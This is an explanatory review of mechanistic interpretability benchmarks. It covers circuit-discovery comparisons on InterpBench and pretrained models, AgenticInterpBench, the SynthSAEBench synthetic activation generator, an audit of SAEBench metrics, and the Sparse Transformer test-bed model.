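The last column compares scores from randomly chosen tasks, so 0.5 would mean no difference. The *p*-values seem to measure how consistently ACDC wins on the *same* task. The paper names an unpaired test, but with 16 models that test couldn't give a *p*-value of 0.028 when the value in the last column is only 0.54. ACDC's advantage over edge SP is therefore consistent but tiny, and the paper overstates it by concluding that ACDC is substantially better than both versions of SP.

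The evidence that ACDC outperforms node SP is stronger. When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023, they compared the two methods mainly on circuits that people had found by hand and saw no clear difference, but one appeared when InterpBench tested them on known circuits. However, the score measures connections, and node SP only chooses components. InterpBench counted a connection as chosen whenever node SP kept both of its ends, which may include many false ones. Since edge SP scores so close to ACDC, this coarse way of counting could explain much of node SP's lower score.

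Scoring details can change conclusions about circuits elsewhere too. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared two versions of a transformer trained to write short proofs. The two seemed to share most of their important attention heads when Sheng and Fu broke ties in a fixed order, but far fewer when they broke them at random.

EAP did poorly, possibly because the models' gradients were very small. The gradients may have been small because training continued until the models passed every intervention test. If pretrained models don't have such small gradients, EAP's poor results are due more to the test bed than to the method.

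### The same methods in pretrained models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark whose name stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested circuit discovery on four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks were IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They also trained a model of the InterpBench type with a known IOI circuit. (Another part of MIB tests ways of locating a single variable, such as the carried digit in a sum. There, the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons.)

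For the pretrained models, they measured faithfulness at many circuit sizes. If *m* is the difference in logits between two answers, the faithfulness of circuit *C* in model *N* is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − *f*| over circuits that keep anything from none to all of the connections, so 0 is best. On IOI, the results included:

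| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Gemma 2 2B (CMD) | Llama 3.1 8B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
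| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Some of the ranking carries over. The activations version of EAP-IG is at or near the top in every column, and attribution patching of whole components is always well behind it. But other methods change position. The information flow routes method, which keeps a connection if one component's output resembles the next one's input, ties with the inputs version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but does worse than random on Gemma and Llama. Exact patching is best on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit, although Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow.

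Excluding exact patching, nine variants have scores on all three of the smallest models. Their ranking on the known circuit correlates at about 0.35 with their ranking on GPT-2 small and 0.58 with their ranking on Qwen. The rank correlation between GPT-2 small and Qwen is 0.89. These figures are rough because they come from rounded scores for a few closely related methods, but the rankings on the two pretrained models are clearly more similar to each other than either is to the ranking on the known circuit.

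The metrics may explain this disagreement. CMD replaces the signals outside a circuit with values from another prompt, which favours methods that search for circuits in the same way. For example, EAP using average values beat ordinary EAP on the known circuit (0.78 to 0.73) but did far worse on GPT-2 small (0.29 to 0.03, where lower is better). Calculating CMD for the known-circuit model too would show how much of the disagreement comes from the metric.

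Mueller and colleagues didn't test ACDC or SP, but they did compare EAP with EAP-IG, where InterpBench found a large gap. In pretrained models, the activations version of EAP-IG, which InterpBench appears to have used, beat EAP on 5 of the 11 combinations of model and task, tied on 3 and lost on 3. All three losses were on multiple-choice questions in Llama.

EAP therefore does much better in pretrained models than its InterpBench results suggest. The InterpBench team makes much the same lower-bound argument as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, that a method failing on the benchmark won't give faithful results in leading language models. EAP looks like a counterexample, because its low CMD shows that the circuits it found in Llama were faithful, though it doesn't prove that they were the right ones.

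### A direct comparison of the two kinds of model

In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four methods on ten InterpBench tasks and on four tasks in pretrained language models, and scored all of them in the same way. For each task they fixed the size of the circuit, ran each method 30 times, and measured how often the resulting circuits gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. (For the greater-than task, which is to complete a date range with a later year, they counted correct answers instead.)

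| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench, average of ten tasks | 86.7% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| IOI | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-than | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Completing Python documentation | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Completing acronyms | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

EAP-IG had the highest score on all ten InterpBench tasks, but on only one of the four tasks that used pretrained models. It beat plain EAP more consistently, on 13 of the 14 tasks. Edge SP averaged at least 93% on every InterpBench task, which did not predict how badly it would do on acronyms. Geng and colleagues limited each run to 30 minutes and edge SP to 300 training updates, which may have affected the ranking. They didn't include node SP, so neither comparison has an equivalent of the *p* = 0.0004 result.

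These scores also show why known circuits are useful. On every InterpBench task, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the full model at least as often as the known circuit did. On a task that reverses a sequence, they matched it 100% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the known circuit. Since they had the same number of connections as the known circuit but matched the model at a different rate, they must have included some wrong connections. Someone who didn't know the correct circuit would conclude from the 100% score that EAP-IG had made no mistakes.

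Geng and colleagues mainly asked whether faithfulness can identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They compared pairs of circuits found by the same method, scoring faithfulness by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. In 18.0% of pairs from the pretrained models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new prompts, compared with 8.7% on InterpBench. The problem occurs in both, but InterpBench understates how common it is in pretrained models.

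InterpBench is also misleading about which methods the problem affects most. In pretrained models, the rate was highest for EAP-IG (24.4%) and lowest for edge SP (13.2%), but on InterpBench it was highest for edge SP (16.2%) and lowest for EAP-IG (2.5%). This is partly because EAP-IG's circuits scored 100% on most InterpBench tasks, and when both circuits in a pair score 100%, there is no worse one to favour.

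The proposed cause seems to be the same in both settings. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes what the components inside it receive, so a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and put back some of the original signals. This corrected the ranking in 47 of 50 InterpBench pairs and 49 of 50 pretrained ones. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which made success easier, but counted a correction only if it also held on new prompts.

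### AgenticInterpBench: explaining the parts

Even after a circuit has been correctly identified, someone still has to explain what its components do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used InterpBench to test whether AI agents can do this. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, released in June 2026, covers 84 circuits with 163 components. Because each component carries out a known step of a program, the researchers could label it with one of five roles, such as "aggregator", and describe what it does. They left out IOI because an agent might just remember the published answer.

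Their agent receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a role, and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal, with up to three attempts. They then tried the same agent on a ten-component circuit in the pretrained Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers:

| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Llama 3 descriptions: correct, partly correct, wrong |
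|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 8, 2, 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 1, 2, 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 6, 3, 1 |

Always answering "mapper", the most common of the five roles, would be right 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing uniformly at random.

Gemini's descriptions were narrowly the best on the benchmark but by far the worst on the Llama circuit. Gemini often described components as producing the answer when their output only correlated with it. The benchmark gave little opportunity for this mistake, because an InterpBench circuit should contain only components that matter, whereas the Llama circuit included redundant ones by design. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but this result shows that the benchmark can miss an important weakness.

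An agent can also identify a circuit's task without studying the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent when both used the same underlying model. But it ran an intervention on only 15 of the 31 circuits, and in 4 cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

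### One small circuit per model

Most of these circuits are very small. The 84 in AgenticInterpBench average 1.94 components, and only 43 of the 163 components are attention heads, so at least 41 of the circuits have no attention heads. A task such as tripling every number in a list needs only an MLP. By contrast, much of the difficulty in the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small comes from how heads in different layers affect one another.

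Each InterpBench network also performs only one task, so a discovery method would pass even if it merely found components the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found this problem in pretrained models with two to four billion parameters. They used EAP-IG to find circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks, then ablated them. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had 56% of their combined components in common, while the circuits that EAP-IG and a second discovery method found for the same task had only 23% in common.

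A network trained on one task also has too few features to need superposition. *InterpBench* leaves out tests of sparse autoencoders for this reason, and suggests building models that each contain many circuits.

Finally, people or GPT-4 chose the algorithms, and training by gradient descent might have produced others. Zhong and colleagues' networks learned different algorithms for modular addition depending on their attention, and neither algorithm is one that most programmers would write. The realism checks compare weights and responses to ablation, but they don't test whether a natural model trained on the same task would use the same steps.

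A natural circuit may not have such a clear boundary. InterpBench repeated its replacement test on GPT-2 small, using the published IOI circuit. Leaving aside the first MLP, which the published circuit doesn't cover, replacing a component inside the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. Some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it.

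## SynthSAEBench: synthetic activations with known features

InterpBench's networks have too few features to need superposition, so researchers can't use them to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SynthSAEBench uses a program instead of a network to generate activations from thousands of overlapping features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench in February 2026. Papers on new SAE designs already tended to include a synthetic test, but each paper used its own, often tiny, test, so their results were hard to compare.

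### How the generator makes an activation

Each feature *i* has a direction **d**<sub>i</sub> of length 1 and a target probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of firing. For every sample, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws a number *g*<sub>i</sub> for each feature from a normal distribution, with correlations between features.
2. It marks a feature as firing if the number exceeds a threshold that depends on *p*<sub>i</sub>.
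3. It draws a strength for each feature that fires.
4. It applies a hierarchy. A child feature such as "dog" can fire only if its parent, "animal", does, and its strength scales with the parent's. If "dog" and "bird" both pass their thresholds, the program keeps one at random.
5. It multiplies each remaining direction by its strength and adds up the results.

Apart from the hierarchy, this amounts to

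$$z_i = \mathbf{1}\big[g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)\big], \qquad c_i = z_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i), \qquad \mathbf{a} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) is the point that a normal draw exceeds with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, *ε*<sub>i</sub> is random noise, and **b** is a small constant vector.

Take three invented features in two dimensions:

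| | Animal | Dog (child of animal) | French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Target probability | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability used for the draw | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Threshold | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Number drawn | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Fires? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strength drawn | 5.5 | 4.0 | – |
| Strength after scaling | 5.5 | 4.4 | – |

"Dog" should fire on 5% of samples but can fire only on the 20% that contain "animal", so the program uses a probability of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The strength of "animal" is 10% above its mean of 5, which raises "dog" from 4.0 to 4.4. If the number for "animal" had been 0.5, neither feature would have fired.

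Without **b**, the activation is 5.5 × (1, 0) + 4.4 × (0, 1) = (5.5, 4.4). Its dot product with the "French" direction is 6.82, which is higher than the strength of either feature that is present. The SAE receives only the pair (5.5, 4.4), and training has to find the three directions from many such pairs.

### The standard configuration

The standard benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so its overlaps are much smaller than in the example. On average, the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. Most features belong to one of 128 family trees, each with 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, and the other 5,504 stand alone. Firing probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%, and a sample has 34 active features on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the strengths so that the activations are about as long as those in one layer of Pythia-160M,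 a small language model.

They recommend giving SAEs 4,096 latents and 200 million samples. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU. In the later audit described below, Chanin needed about 12 hours for each of the longer runs on a real model, Gemma-2-2b.

### Absorption and hedging

SAEs can fail on these data even though every feature is a direction, because the training objective sometimes favours the wrong directions.

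Suppose that an SAE has one latent for "animal" and one for "dog", both pointing along the true directions. It needs both to reconstruct a sample that contains a dog. But if the "dog" latent points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the sample alone. Using one latent is sparser, so training tends to favour this solution, and the "animal" latent stops firing on dogs. This fault is called feature absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of the tokens beginning with S but does not fire on an arbitrary 5%, where another latent has absorbed the feature.

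Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents. Suppose that feature 2 accompanies feature 1 a fraction *q* of the time, never appears without it, and has no latent of its own. If both features have strength 1 and are orthogonal, and feature 1's latent always fires with strength 1 along **d**<sub>1</sub> + *t***d**<sub>2</sub>, the average squared error when it fires is

$$q(1-t)^2 + (1-q)\,t^2$$

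This is smallest when *t* = *q*. So if the features occur together half the time, the best latent points along **d**<sub>1</sub> + 0.5**d**<sub>2</sub>, and its cosine similarity with the true feature is only 0.89. More training won't help, because the mixture reconstructs the data better than the true feature does. The benchmark has four features for every latent, so there are many chances for this mixing to occur.

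### The SAE designs

The designs in the benchmark differ mainly in how they decide which latents are active:

| Design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | Any positive latent is active, but training penalises the total activation |
| BatchTopK | The largest activations across a whole batch survive, so the number can vary between samples |
| JumpReLU | Each latent has a threshold that it learns during training |
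| Matryoshka | BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must also reconstruct the input on their own |
| Matching Pursuit | The SAE selects latents one at a time, always taking the one that best matches what is still unexplained |

The nested Matryoshka design discourages absorption. If the smallest set, the first 128 latents, includes "animal" but not "dog", it can reconstruct part of a dog sample only by using "animal". The loss therefore favors an "animal" latent that keeps firing on dogs.

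Matching Pursuit can select the wrong features even when the SAE's directions are perfect. In the example above, it would start with "French", which has the highest dot product, 6.82. Subtracting 6.82 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation leaves roughly (1.41, −1.06). The best match for this remainder is "animal", with a strength of 1.41. After two steps, only about 2% of the activation's squared length remains unexplained, but the SAE has selected "French" and "animal" when the true features were "animal" and "dog".

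### What the first tests found

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored the SAEs in three ways:

- **Matched cosine similarity** pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages the absolute similarity. Random directions would score about 0.15.
- **F1** treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).
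- **Explained variance** measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. It doesn't depend on the true features, so researchers can also calculate it for real models.

SynthSAEBench trained each SAE design with average numbers of active latents from 15 to 45, using five random seeds for each. Matryoshka SAEs generally recovered the features best, with a top F1 of about 0.88 and a matched cosine similarity of 0.78, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. They did worse with an average of 15 active latents, apparently because many latents almost never fired. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly.

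Shrinking the activation space, which makes the features overlap more, reduced the explained variance of every design except Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose, while its F1 and matched cosine similarity fell, probably because greater overlap creates more ways to reduce error by using a feature that isn't present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is why researchers have found it hard to improve on the simple encoders of ordinary SAEs.

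None of these SAEs came close to the supervised probes' average F1 of 0.974. The probes were trained on labelled examples, and their thresholds were tuned to maximise F1. An SAE latent, by contrast, counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero, so weak accidental activations lower its precision.

### Five similarities to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that their synthetic data reproduce five things that researchers have seen in SAEs for language models:

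1. Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs on real models, despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching Pursuit SAEs do poorly on SAEBench despite good reconstruction.
3. SAE latents are worse classifiers than supervised probes.
4. Letting more latents be active raises recall but lowers precision.
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

SynthSAEBench concludes that performance on its benchmark transfers to real SAEs, which is too strong. The trade-off between precision and recall would appear in almost any data, since a detector that fires more often catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both come close to giving each latent a cut-off, so their similar results are also unsurprising. Supervised probes have an obvious advantage wherever labels are available.

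The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are more informative because they could easily have been the opposite. Only these two results depend on SAEBench.

### The audit of SAEBench

SAEBench has eight metrics, and Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare over 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs were best on five metrics. In May 2026, Chanin used three tests to audit the metrics meant to measure overall quality.

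The simplest was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Any difference between the scores must then be noise in the metric.

Chanin also tracked SAEs for Gemma-2-2b during training, to check whether their scores rose and whether the metrics could be used to distinguish the SAEs. This test produced the rank correlations between metrics of 0.44 for SAEs of different designs and 0.08 for similar ones. The SAEs of different designs were BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with either 50 or 100 active latents. The similar ones were four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested sizes they used at each training step.

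These correlations are rough because each comes from a ranking of only four SAEs. The metrics disagreed about the second group even though its SAEs were not equally good in every respect. The basic reconstruction measures ranked them in the same order in all three training runs. Only seven of the 34 scores that Chanin examined showed a clear difference between the variants, and four of those were basic reconstruction and activity measures.

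For the remaining test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's synthetic data, built artificial versions of three metrics, and checked whether SAEs that had recovered the true features scored higher on them. The other metrics need real text or a real language model.

| Metric | Question it asks | Variation between reruns | Rank correlation with recovery of true directions | Trend during training on Gemma |
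|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Can a few latents identify a concept, such as a text's language? | 0.3–1.2% | +0.49 to +0.87 | Improves |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.2% | – | Improves |
| RAVEL (main score) | Can editing latents move Paris to Japan but leave its language French? | 0.2% | – | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a latent well enough to predict when it fires? | 0.5% | – | Improves |
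| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does ablating 10 latents remove a classifier's bias? | 4.4% | +0.65 | Declines for two of four SAEs |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does ablating 10 latents for one class spare the classifiers for others? | 39% | −0.03 | Improves |

Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. In addition to the problems in the table and SCR's low score for a perfect SAE, both scores fell during training for all four SAEs in the first group when the test ablated 50 or more latents.

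The remaining metrics have problems too. In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma, so that each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. This should ruin an SAE, since it is supposed to discover those directions. But its sparse probing score only went from 0.858 to 0.857, and its scores on sae-probes and automated interpretability didn't change, because these metrics use only the encoder. The rejected metrics, SCR and TPP, worked better on this check, as both fell to about zero. RAVEL also detected the damage, falling from 0.697 to 0.290.

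Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, 0.87 compared with 0.90 on automated interpretability, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on RAVEL.

Some of these handicapped SAEs are less random than they sound. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6. The other versions froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random values and trained the rest. When Chanin randomised both parts and tuned only the threshold, the sparse probing score fell from 0.858 for the intact SAE to 0.744. So a completely random SAE does score worse on the metrics, but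 a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

### Two benchmarks that support each other

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support SynthSAEBench partly by citing the success of Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench as evidence that their synthetic data are realistic. Chanin's audit then relies partly on SynthSAEBench in arguing for and against the SAEBench metrics. If the synthetic data exaggerated something that helps Matryoshka SAEs, and a metric on real models happened to favour them too, the two benchmarks would agree, but this would not show that the data are realistic or the metric is sound. Chanin also worked on all three, as first author of SynthSAEBench, sole author of the audit and a co-author of SAEBench.

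Two of the audit's three tests don't use synthetic data, so the reasoning is not entirely circular. Reruns give good reason to distrust a single TPP score, since the scores averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. SCR's decline during training on Gemma is also evidence against it, provided that training improves what SCR measures in an SAE. The positive verdict on sparse probing depends more on the synthetic data, because low noise and rising scores show that a metric is consistent, but only the synthetic test compares it with the true features.

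TPP's poor result on that test also depends on the generator's settings. When Chanin included the perfect SAE and three deliberately broken ones, TPP's correlation with feature recovery was only 0.18 on the standard data, but between 0.65 and 0.77 on three variants whose features fired more often, less often or with more variable strength. Each correlation comes from only nine SAEs, including those four easy cases, but the results make it hard to say that TPP fails on synthetic data in general.

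Rejecting SCR and TPP also weakens the comparison between the two benchmarks, because they are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs came first. The other three are RAVEL, sparse probing and a measure of absorption. The audit left out the absorption measure because it diagnoses one fault rather than overall quality. Matryoshka SAEs may well be better on real models, but the evidence is weaker than a lead on five metrics suggests.

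### Another generator, another winner

If Matryoshka SAEs do well because they handle hierarchy, they should lose their advantage on data without hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried a deeper hierarchy, and Matryoshka SAEs still performed best, but they don't report a test with the hierarchy removed.

Korznikov and colleagues used a generator with no hierarchy and no correlations. It had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample, and each SAE had as many latents as there were features. In one test, some features were much more common than others, as in real text. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on each sample, recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered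 99.9%, while BatchTopK found a close match for only three of the 3,200.

It isn't clear that hierarchy explains the different ranking. Their features also overlap more than twice as much as those in SynthSAEBench, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK. Which design recovers the features best seems to depend a lot on how the data is built. Both sets of results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features, so that conclusion depends less on the data.

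### What the generator leaves out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn about unknown settings and unmodelled properties. They also acknowledge that some concepts in language models may not be linear, whereas their synthetic features are linear by construction. For example, a circular representation of the months can't appear unless someone builds it in. They describe their correlations and hierarchy as simplified too.

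The correlations are weak. With the standard settings, the numbers drawn for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05 in size. If it is positive, two features that each fire on 1% of samples will fire together about 40% more often than by chance. Words such as "December" and "Christmas" are probably linked much more strongly in real text. Varying the correlations had little effect on the scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the larger effects of overlap and hierarchy masked it. The benchmark therefore mainly tests how well SAEs handle overlap and hierarchy.

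### Tuning an SAE to the benchmark

SAEs have since matched the supervised probes. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's creators had Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem in a loop, proposing changes, running experiments and writing reports. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 within another day with occasional suggestions from the researcher. Matched cosine similarity rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

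One change was an encoder, based on a 2010 algorithm, that revises its estimate of the active latents over a few passes. Using more than three passes improved reconstruction but made the latents match the true features less well, similar to the problem with Matching Pursuit.

The score of 0.97 means that an SAE can detect these features as well as the probes do without training on labels, although Claude used the true features indirectly by choosing between designs based on their scores. The features' directions remain harder to recover. When the researcher gave a 4,096-latent decoder the true feature activations, its matched cosine similarity still reached only about 0.87. Hedging would explain this, since a decoder can add parts of missing features to its latents even when the encoder is perfect.

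It is still unclear whether any of these improvements carry over to real models. The new encoder seemed to break on language models with one setting, and with gentler settings the researcher couldn't distinguish its effect from noise in SAEBench. Testing a single change properly can take over $1,000 of compute. A commenter on the post reported reaching an even higher F1 of 0.989 by removing latents that don't help the reconstruction, but hadn't tried the method on SAEBench. The researcher suspects that Claude partly fitted its design to this one synthetic model, and plans to test the ideas on a set of models with different properties.

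## The Sparse Transformer: a small language model with known units

SynthSAEBench has known features but no network, and InterpBench's networks don't process language. Korznikov and colleagues designed the Sparse Transformer, a small language model released in October 2026, to fill this gap. They intend its neurons to serve as the correct answers against which interpretability methods are checked.

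The model was trained on *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023), a corpus of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Each request included a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words, which kept the stories from being too alike. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write fluent stories of this kind, whereas GPT-2 small, with about 125 million, rarely stays coherent for more than a few words. TinyStories therefore lets researchers study a network that writes real sentences but is small enough to inspect. However, the corpus is limited in variety, with a small vocabulary, simple plots and little general knowledge.

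### Eight neurons at a time

The Sparse Transformer has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Its MLP layers are unusually wide, with 8,192 neurons each, but at every token position only the *K* most active neurons contribute to the output. In the main model, *K* is 8:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Each row of *V*<sub>in</sub> is one neuron's key, the pattern it responds to. Each column of *V*<sub>out</sub> is that neuron's value vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it fires. If *K* were 2 and four neurons had activations of 3, 0.5, 2 and 1, the layer would drop the second and fourth and output 3**v**<sub>1</sub> + 2**v**<sub>3</sub>. Many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply the same rule to a model that has already been trained. The Sparse Transformer applies it throughout training,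 so the model has to learn to predict text with very few neurons at a time.

To measure the cost, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, with MLPs from 1 to 64 times as wide as the residual stream and *K* set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. If *M* is the width multiplier, the loss roughly follows

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

By this formula, cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide offsets this increase. The main model, with *M* = 32, needs eight times as many neurons to reach about the same loss as a dense model with *M* = 4. Doubling the main model's width would have left 22.9% of its neurons dead (almost never firing), up from 3.5%.

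Korznikov and colleagues hope that this trade-off will lead to larger interpretable models. But all 35 models share a random seed and a corpus of toddler-level stories. More varied text might need many more features at once, and a limit of eight could then hurt performance much more.

### What is known and what is measured

By construction, each MLP output in the Sparse Transformer is a sum of at most eight known vectors with known coefficients. An ordinary MLP's output is also a known sum of its neurons' vectors, with far more terms, but nobody uses those neurons as an answer key because most of them seem to be polysemantic. The Sparse Transformer's neurons are a better answer key only if each has a specific meaning, which has to be measured.

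Korznikov and colleagues tested 100 random neurons with an automated interpretability score. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini read the passages that activated it most strongly and wrote a description. Using only that description, GPT-4o-mini then predicted whether the neuron fired on each of 20 new examples, half of which activated it.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 |
| Dense, *M* = 1 | 0.565 |
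| Dense, *M* = 4 (same loss as the Sparse Transformer) | 0.605 |
| Dense, *M* = 32 (same width) | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer, *M* = 32, *K* = 8 | 0.866 |

Comparison with the dense model of equal width shows that most of the gain comes from the limit on active neurons. The table is also evidence against Eldan and Li's suggestion that small models trained on TinyStories are fairly interpretable. The dense models here are small and trained on the same stories, but their neurons score little better than guessing.

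The score depends only on when a neuron fires, not on its effect on the output. In Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks, the same kind of score didn't change when he shuffled an SAE's output directions. The evidence about neurons' effects on the output is less systematic. Korznikov and colleagues' profiles of 20 random neurons include the tokens each one promotes. For example, one neuron in the last layer fires on "made sure" and strongly promotes "to".

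A neuron might also be a real unit of the model's computation without matching a single concept. The limit of eight favors neurons that can do two related jobs, much as sparsity leads SAEs to absorb one feature into another. The answer key covers only the MLP layers, because the attention heads are ordinary.

### The circuit that predicts "eat"

Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a variation on an example from Eldan and Li, the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could produce it alone. They found 11, in three groups:

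1. In the first layer, some neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to".
2. In the first two layers, others respond to a character's hunger and to the character's name.
3. In the last three layers, the remaining neurons promote verbs, and "eat" in particular.

When they set all MLP neurons except these 11 to zero, the probability of "eat" stayed at 96% of its original value. When they zeroed only these 11, it fell to 20%, whereas zeroing 11 random neurons left it almost unchanged. When they forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

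They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to retain 95% of the probability, and the median was 12. These numbers are small partly because few neurons are active in the first place. With about ten tokens, five layers and eight neurons per position, at most about 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons are active on the "eat" prompt. Zeroing neurons is also less crude than usual here, because nearly all of them are normally zero.

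A circuit can produce the answer on its own without the model relying on it. For a prompt about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the "mirror", three neurons retain 96% of the probability. But without those three, the rest of the model still gives "mirror" a probability of about 90%, so it must have other ways of reaching the answer. The circuits also leave every attention head in place, so in the "eat" example they don't explain how information about Jack's hunger gets from the third word to the last.

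### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

So far, researchers have mainly used the test bed to compare transcoders with SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained one of each for the output of the model's middle layer. Each had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the same as the layer itself.

For each true value vector **v**<sub>i</sub>, they found the closest direction **r**<sub>j</sub> that the method had learned, and averaged the similarities:

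$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{r}_j)$$

The transcoder's 0.709 and the SAE's 0.465 correspond to angles of about 45° and 62°. With this many latents in 256 dimensions, random directions would score about 0.24. Both methods' scores are somewhat inflated because several neurons can match the same latent.

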